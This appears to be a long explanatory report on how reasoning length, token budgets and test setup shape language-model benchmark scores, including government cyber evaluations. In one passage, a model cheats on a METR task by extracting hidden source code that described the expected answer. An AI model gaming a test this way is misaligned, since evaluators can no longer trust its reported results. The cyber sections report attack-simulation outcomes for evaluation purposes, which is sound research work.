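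These measurements cover only traces that ended correctly, so they can reveal wasted tokens but not lost answers. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured both. They collected 16 traces from each of six open-weight models on each of 963 questions, cut every trace about once every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. They then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and calculated

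overthinking ratio = share of the trace's tokens written after that cut

accuracy degradation = accuracy at that cut − accuracy at the end of the trace

Suppose a 5,000-token trace gives its best result, 14 correct answers out of 16, after 2,000 tokens, and gives 12 out of 16 at the end. The overthinking ratio is then 60%, and the accuracy degradation is 12.5 points. The table gives the six models' averages for both measures, and their accuracy when Guan and colleagues removed the whole trace.

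| Test | No reasoning | Full trace | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

Reasoning roughly doubled average accuracy. The accuracy lost by reasoning past the best cutoff point was much smaller than this gain, and it had little to do with how much of the trace was redundant. MATH-500, for example, had the highest overthinking ratio but the lowest loss. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but in some later parts of the traces, steps that lowered accuracy outnumbered steps that raised it.

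The table may overstate the token savings. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each answer after cutting the reasoning short, and their mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore keep working on the problem in its answer, and the overthinking ratio doesn't count those tokens.

### Why the best stopping point looks too good

The nine-point loss is also too high, because choosing the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. If the model's true accuracy were 50% throughout a trace, then with 30 cuts and 16 answers at each, the best cut would show about 75% by chance. The calculation would give a loss of about 25 points, although the true accuracy never changed.

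Guan and colleagues tested how far this matters by recalculating the loss with fewer answers per cut.

| Answers per cut | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.1 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.9 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

The loss shrinks almost linearly with 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This estimate is rough, but it is below the published 95% interval of 8.4 to 9.7 points, which treats the accuracy measured at each cut as exact.

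Even a perfectly measured loss would overstate what a user could gain, because finding the best place to cut a trace requires knowing the correct answer. Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy that three ways of stopping could each achieve with that knowledge. Always using the full trace gave 72.3% by their repeated-answer measure.

| What the method chooses | Best possible accuracy | Share of the full token budget needed to match full traces |
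|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | About 73% | 71.4% |
| One token limit for each question | About 76% | 35.0% |
| A separate stopping point for each trace | About 81% | 14.2% |

More than half of the nine-point gain therefore depends on choosing a different stopping point for each trace, which is also where lucky measurements have the most influence. One stopping point per question isn't enough because two traces by the same model on the same question differed in overthinking ratio by 20 points on average. Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each type, and all three fell short of these limits.

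### Correct answers that the model abandons

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call overthinking verbose if the model still ends with the correct answer it had reached, and harmful if it ends with a wrong one. In one of their examples, a model had to say which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though its own explanation implied that herring would increase.

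They cut each trace at every line break and made the model answer. Most of their experiments used models that read images, but they also tested two models on text alone.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopping at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
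| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The last column counts a question as solved if the model gives the correct answer at any cut, which makes it more like pass@k than pass@1. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 373 steps, and 373 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the correct answer 31% of the time. Answers at neighbouring cuts are far from independent, so guessing can't account for most of the 91.7%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, a model that considers each option in turn may briefly settle on the right one without good reason.

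Estimates of harmful overthinking depend heavily on how it is measured. Caldarella and colleagues found it on a third of AIME questions with both models. Guan and colleagues, who sampled 16 answers at each cut, found an average loss of about 5 points on AIME problems. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against the guessing explanation by comparing question formats. Among questions that the image-reading models solved at some point, the rate of harmful overthinking was 11% for multiple choice and 24% for open answers. If guessing were the cause, the rate should be higher for multiple choice, where a lucky guess is easiest. The result is reasonable evidence that models do abandon well-founded answers, although open questions may also have been harder and given the models more opportunities to change their answers.

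They also tried a stopping rule that doesn't need the correct answer. Ending each trace once its answer had stayed the same for two consecutive steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. Waiting for five unchanged steps gave 64.3%. Some traces reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one, but stopping all traces early lost more correct answers than it saved.

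### Granting different budgets

Changing the token budget tests a variable that users can control. Qwen3 models have a thinking budget, which limits the reasoning trace separately from the final answer. When the trace reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer from the reasoning it has. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen team didn't train the models specifically to answer from incomplete reasoning. This ability emerged after the team trained them to answer both with and without a reasoning trace.

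The team varied the token budget for Qwen3-235B-A22B on four tests in mathematics, programming and science. Accuracy rose smoothly as the budget grew, and the team expected further gains beyond 32,000 tokens. These results are compatible with truncation studies, which find that further reasoning spoils some correct answers. Suppose raising the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens corrects eight answers in a hundred and spoils three. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but a researcher who picks the best stopping point for each trace will still count the three spoiled answers as harm from overthinking.

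Reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. The same Qwen3 model scored 81.5% on the 2025 AIME with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to users' requests, it scored 95.6% with reasoning and 96.1% without. These scores cover only two modes, so they don't show how accuracy changes at reasoning lengths between them.

On some tasks, more reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern called inverse scaling. Guan and colleagues cite *Inverse scaling in test-time compute* (2025), by Gema, Hägele and others, as reporting worse performance with larger reasoning budgets on selected tasks and settings. Varying the budget on the same questions gives stronger evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy than comparing answers that happen to be short or long. The result also shows that gains from longer reasoning on mathematics and programming tests may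 not carry over to other tasks. But results from selected tasks don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

A larger budget doesn't necessarily make a model reason for longer, either. In July 2026, Preet, Lin and Patel (*ReasonLab*, 2026) compared the tokens they granted models with the tokens the models used on multiple-choice questions. With an 8,192-token reasoning budget, four commercial models used averages of 590 to 1,611 tokens, or 7% to 20% of the budget. The table shows accuracy for the two models that wrote no reasoning when it was switched off. The models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

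| Model | Reasoning off | Budget of 1,024 tokens | Budget of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 70.2% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's gain came from turning reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question at the smaller budget without improving its accuracy. Across all four models, increasing the budget eightfold added 342 to 788 tokens per question and 0.5 to 2.1 points of accuracy.

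If a model stops by itself after 600 tokens, raising the limit from 8,192 to 24,576 doesn't test what another 16,000 tokens of reasoning would do. A flat curve like GPT-5.4's therefore doesn't show that more reasoning is useless. A model that averages 600 tokens per question could also still run out on the hardest ones. The "off" setting needs checking too, because some models reason anyway. The original GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that prevented it.

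### Where the inverted U holds

The claim that accuracy follows an inverted U as reasoning gets longer rests on studies whose designs can't all support the same conclusion. Among the studies cited for it in Hu and colleagues' survey, one sorted separate traces by length and two raised the reasoning budget on selected tasks, according to Guan and colleagues.

When answers are sorted by length, accuracy follows an inverted U fairly well for R1 and its 7-billion-parameter student on MATH-500, less well for QwQ-32B, and poorly for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The curve can still help predict which answers are wrong, so a user who gets an unusually long answer from R1 to a similar problem has good reason to check it, whatever made it long. But the curve gives no reason to expect that a shorter length limit would have produced a better answer.

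Truncating a trace supports a causal claim about that trace, because only the stopping point changes. In Guan and colleagues' data, accuracy typically rises early and then changes little for a long stretch, during which some traces lose a correct answer. This curve is much gentler than R1's sorted answers suggest. The size of the loss depends on how researchers choose the best stopping point and how many answers they sample there.

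Budget experiments can show how the reasoning limit a user sets affects accuracy. Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy on mathematics, programming and science kept rising over the range tested. The four commercial models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose slightly or levelled off. Inverse scaling on selected tasks shows that accuracy can also decline, so evaluators need to check for this on each kind of task and can't assume that accuracy always peaks and then falls. They also need to record the tokens used at each budget. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model gains nothing from further reasoning or stopped reasoning before it reached the limit.

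Zhai and colleagues prove that if a reward ignores length, no policy with a finite average number of steps can be optimal. Their proof assumes that each attempt at progress has some chance of success and that later steps never undo progress already made. Under those assumptions, more reasoning can waste tokens but can't lower accuracy. The theorem therefore explains long traces, but not why accuracy falls as traces get longer on the far side of an inverted U.

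These truncation and budget experiments allowed at most about 32,000 reasoning tokens, which was enough for most of their questions. Agents can use millions of tokens, and the point where accuracy levels off on short questions doesn't predict where it will level off for agents.

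## Benchmarks rerun at many token budgets

Evaluators usually stop agents at a fixed token limit, partly to save money. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of what evaluations miss because of these limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. They found large gains beyond the usual budgets on some and almost none on others.

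### Seven benchmarks and twelve models

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six attempted the same tasks on five benchmarks. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's existing data on an overlapping set of models, which brought the total number of models to 12.

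| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Carry out jobs through a computer's command line | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software so that it passes tests | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Write programs that return the answers to very hard mathematics problems | 12 | 1 million | 10 million |
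| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions without tools | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Reply to conversations about health, scored on doctors' criteria | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Break into a small system and find a hidden "flag" | 71 | not compared | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | not compared | 100 million |

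These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its history each time it acts, so the same text is counted once per action. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 100 actions use 10 million tokens even if the model writes very little. The budgets are therefore not directly comparable with the limits on reasoning traces in earlier sections.

Published evaluations often give a time limit or a maximum number of turns instead of a token budget. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to token budgets by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached the limit. Of the 61 published sources they reviewed, 42 gave no token limit.

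All the models in the main experiment ran in the same simple agent program at a high effort setting, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the program used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary written by the model, so that the run could continue past the limit of the context window. Such settings can change scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning on compaction and keeping the model's earlier reasoning on a benchmark of puzzle games.

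Each model made five attempts at each task without feedback and five with it, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Without feedback, the program replied only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and it ended the attempt after a fully correct answer. To prevent endless loops, a separate language model ended an attempt when the last three or more submissions were equivalent. The cybersecurity data also came from five attempts per task, all with feedback on success.

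### How a capability curve is computed

For each attempt i, McFadyen and colleagues take the score of the best submission, s_i, and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, κ_i. At a budget of t tokens, the attempt counts as

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts, which is the share of attempts that have found the correct answer within t tokens. Suppose a model makes four attempts. Three find the correct answer, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The model's score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. One set of long runs gives the whole curve, so evaluators don't have to repeat the test at every budget. This assumes that a model with a budget of 1 million tokens would behave as it did in the first million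 tokens of a longer run.

A curve computed this way can't fall, because an attempt still counts as a success if the model finds the correct answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve therefore can't show overthinking or inverse scaling. If it is still rising when the test ends, it gives only a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out.

McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30), which gives the gain per tenfold increase. A rise from 60% to 62%, for example, is a rate of 6.6 points. They treat anything below 1 point as nearly flat. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000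 tokens.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares scores at the top of the usual budget range with those at the study's limit. It averages over models and both feedback conditions, and the figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Change in budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
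|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its budget rose by just over a third. HealthBench scores, by contrast, were insensitive to the budget in this setup, barely rising with 600 times as many tokens. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, gains varied across models by nearly as much as the average gain, so the average would be misleading for many models.

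The FrontierMath figure is also the least reliable. The test has only 12 problems, so each counts for 8.3 percentage points, and the average gain is about 1.4 problems. The problems are public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have been trained on some of them. The Cyber CTFs are better evidence that ordinary budgets understate ability, because they include 71 tasks and all ten models kept improving as the budget grew.

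SWE-Bench Pro's curve is flat, but these models, in this agent program, seldom made use of the extra tokens. Without feedback, 92% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% used up the 30 million tokens. With feedback, almost none used them up. The curve therefore doesn't show what the models would gain from a program that kept them searching.

The paper reports smaller software gains than AISI's own summary, mostly because its comparison starts at larger token budgets. It begins at 7.3 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other, after much of the rise has already happened. AISI's summary reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

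The two reports probably also use different units, with AISI giving relative increases and the paper giving percentage points. AISI reports a similar increase of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, up to 5 million tokens. If that meant percentage points, it would exceed the paper's total gain of 11.9 points, which is measured from a much lower starting budget. That is impossible if scores never fall as the budget grows. A relative increase fits, because the models averaged about 42% at 5 million tokens, so a 22% relative rise would be 7 or 8 points. On the software benchmarks, where they averaged about 66% at the largest budgets, a 25% relative rise would be roughly 13 points.

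An evaluator who uses the lower end of the published range would therefore miss far more than 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Some published tests of that benchmark stop after 50 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at about half a million tokens.

### Credit for the best of many submissions

The study counts a task as solved if any submission is correct. This is more generous than normal use, where most users receive one answer and nobody tells the model whether it is right. The next table shows how much the models gained from submitting again. In its HealthBench results, a reply counts as solved if it scores at least 0.38, the median.

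| Benchmark | First submission (approximate) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 56% | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| HealthBench | 36% | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| TerminalBench | 55% | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |

The objection applies most strongly to Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered about 24% of questions correctly at first, about 33% when they could resubmit without feedback, and about 50% when they knew which submissions had failed. As with pass@k, both gains depend on someone who can recognise a correct answer. The models used the extra tokens mostly for more short attempts at the same question, so the 11.9-point gain on this benchmark is more like a rise in pass@k than a benefit of longer reasoning.

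Feedback is more realistic in software, although programmers don't usually have the hidden tests that the benchmark uses. An attacker can tell whether a break-in has worked, so crediting the first success makes sense for the cybersecurity benchmarks. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the attempts without feedback, using only the first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models generally kept a correct answer once they found it. The study's findings about larger budgets and parallel attempts held under every scoring rule, so generous credit raises the curves more than it changes their shape. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among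 the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Repeated submissions would also inflate scores if the grader sometimes accepted wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to grade Humanity's Last Exam and compared a sample of its decisions with those of two stronger models. The grader had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so its mistakes mostly lowered the scores.

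Even the large-budget scores aren't an upper limit on performance, because an evaluator can use the same token budget differently. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, again counting a task as solved if any submission was correct.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
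| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Fresh starts helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model that has settled on a wrong answer has little to correct it. Part of their advantage may come from using more of the token budget, since a long attempt that ends in repeated answers leaves much of it unused. On tasks with tools, ten attempts beat one only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from fresh starts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

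### Reach, reliability and token efficiency

A newer model can score higher on a benchmark by solving tasks that older ones couldn't, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by solving them with fewer tokens, so that more attempts finish within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately.

Reach here means the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the average success rate on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them. If a model makes five attempts at each of four tasks and succeeds five times, twice, once and never, its reach is 50% and its reliability is 70%.

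The table converts their statistical estimates into changes between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 points | +21.8 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 points | +14.6 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10.2 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 points | +60.5 points | −32% (not significant) |
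| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 points | +22.3 points | +7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +9.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) | −49% |

Reach rose on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Token efficiency improved significantly on four, by very different amounts. Newer models might look inefficient because they also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by keeping only the tasks that every model could solve. On those tasks, token savings were 60% for the Cyber CTFs, 39% for TerminalBench, 22% for SWE-Bench Pro and 37% for HealthBench, with still no clear change for Humanity's Last Exam. Harder tasks therefore don't explain the uneven results. FrontierMath had only four problems that all six models solved, too few for the same check.

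A better explanation may be that some work has a minimum length. A model can learn not to repeat a failed command, but it still has to read the files and run the tests. AISI found that tasks that take people longer tend to use more tokens, even in the successful run that uses the fewest.

Average scores also hide the tasks on which newer models did worse than their predecessors. According to AISI, these made up roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

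Because reach and reliability have grown, testing with a small budget can understate the difference between generations. On the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, later models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. This pattern was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks, so AISI's general claim that newer models benefit more from extra compute applies mainly to long tasks with tools. New versions also don't always do better at large budgets, since some shortened models had curves that crossed those of their originals.

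These comparisons don't show whether distillation or reinforcement learning caused the gains, because the models are closed and each release may differ from the last in more than its later training. The large increases in reach are therefore compatible with Yang's much smaller figures for open models, which were also based on a stricter definition and questions with a single written answer.

### Time horizons change with the budget

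Forecasters often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a probability of 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed on 80% of similar cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

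To measure task length, AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length and found the length at which the curve crossed 80%. For a smaller token budget, it counted any success that took more tokens than the budget allowed as a failure and fitted the curve again.

Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of 14-hour tasks within 2.5 million tokens. Its 80% horizon at that budget is two hours. If the same model solves 80% of the 14-hour tasks within 50 million tokens, its 80% horizon at the larger budget is 14 hours.

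AISI reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimated time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier cyber horizon, measured at 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the larger budget raises the newer models' horizons more than the older ones'. If a 4.7-month doubling trend became 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of about 6-fold.

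The direction of this effect is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain. In AISI's earlier post, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, and few of those had measured human times. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also said in that post that it kept the 2.5-million-token limit because recent models succeeded too often without the limit for it to calculate a horizon. The low limit understates what models can do but makes them easier to compare over time.

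Horizons also depend on choices other than the token budget. METR (2026), a research non-profit that estimates horizons for software tasks, found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. At any token budget, the horizon is longer if such attempts count as successes than if they count as failures.

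### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget affects time horizons because it cuts off long tasks first. AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. In both sets, the relationship roughly follows a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

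Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The relationship is too loose to set the budget for a particular task. AISI also offers a rule of thumb: a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. Token use rises faster under this rule than under the fitted law, where a task 60 times as long needs at most 60 times as many tokens. The newest models in AISI's earlier post also did better than the rule suggests. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. The tokens needed for a given length of human work may therefore fall as models improve.

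For any one model, each additional point of success rate takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. It gains about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were not solved until the budget passed 10 million tokens.

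Individual runs of this length are still affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, they cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model.

Evaluators can choose a limit by calculating Irregular's cost per success at several budgets. This measure works like cost per correct answer. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and each uses its full budget.

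| Cost of each attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $50 |
| $4 | 20 | $20 |
| $10 | 24 | $42 |

These figures are invented, but AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in their data. The cheapest point is a sensible budget for someone who wants the work done. An evaluator who has to rule out a dangerous ability needs to test at higher budgets, because the last four successes in the example appear only at $10.

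### AISI's December 2026 cyber result

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI had planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the time and cost of the successful runs.

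| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra could do more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded every time, so its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could not be more reliable, but it took 64% less time and cost 61% less. The cheapest successful run cost about $50.

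AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and no security team was trying to stop them. A configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may also understate its ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Some of the apparent gain in capability from July's GPT-5.6 Sol to its successors could therefore come from where AISI stopped the older model's runs.

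## How far a score depends on the test setup

Besides a token budget, an evaluator has to choose how to word the prompt, how randomly the model picks its tokens, how many attempts to average and which program extracts the answer from the model's output. Researchers have measured the effect of these choices by repeating a test with one setting changed, and some choices change a score more than a new training method does. A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the test questions, which no setting corrects.

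### Answers cut off by the output limit

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K and changed only the maximum answer length.

| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

On a subset of 512 problems, raising the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no right answers wrong. On the full set, raising it again to 4,096 changed seven final answers, one of them from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The average answer grew by three tokens, to 293, because nearly all the answers had already finished within 1,024 tokens.

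A low token limit hurts reasoning models most. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on its reasoning trace and never began its answer, so its score of 8.4% is almost no evidence of its mathematical ability.

The token limit at which accuracy levels off depends on the problems and the effort setting. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attempt each of 186 contest problems 80 times. At high effort, 16% of its answers reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, and at low effort none did. A limit can therefore lower a model's high-effort score without affecting its low-effort score, which makes extra reasoning look less useful than it is. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no answers reach it, and publishing the share that still do.

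### Reading the answer and wording the prompt

A program called an answer extractor tries to find the final answer in a model's text. Verma scored the same stored set of GSM8K answers with three extractors. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.4%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%, and looking for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because that rule often picked up an intermediate result.

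An extractor can also create a false gain from training. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics tend to put their final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical markup, while their base models more often state it in a sentence. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four such models, each with 7 billion parameters, with their base models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. With extractors copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With an extractor that accepted an answer in either form, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models wrote their answers.

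The figure was 77% when language models read the responses instead of Lyu's extractor. It can't be applied directly to published scores, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used some extractors on tests that the extractors' developers had not used them for. It also doesn't hold for every model, since almost none of the gain was due to format in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe.

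The prompt also affects the score. In one experiment, Verma showed Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples before each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders.

Base models and trained models can also need different prompts. A chat template is the fixed text that a developer puts around a user's message. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) report in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 base models did much worse with it. They argue that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the model getting used to the template, since the trained model scores about the same as the base model did without the template.

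### Luck in the attempts and luck in the questions

Suppose a model attempts 30 questions once each and gets 21 right, a score of 70%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the model's true success rate on questions of this kind, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points

A 95% interval runs about 16 points either way, from roughly 54% to 86%.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the attempts, because the model might do better or worse if it tried the same questions again. The rest comes from the questions, because another 30 might have suited it better. With n questions and k attempts at each,

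standard error = √((V + W/k) / n)

where V is the variance of the success rate from question to question, and W is the average of p(1 − p), with p the success rate on each question. Repeated attempts shrink only the W term.

If the model always solves 15 of the questions, solves another 12 half the time and never solves the remaining 3, its average is again 70%, with V = 0.11 and W = 0.10.

| Attempts per question | Error from the attempts alone | Total standard error |
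|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 64 | 0.7 points | 6.1 points |

DeepSeek's 64 attempts at each AIME problem would thus measure this model's accuracy on those 30 problems very precisely, but would predict its accuracy on next year's problems only a little better than a single attempt at each. Using more questions reduces both the error from variation between attempts and the error from the choice of questions. Comparing two models on the same questions also helps, since a hard set tends to lower both scores.

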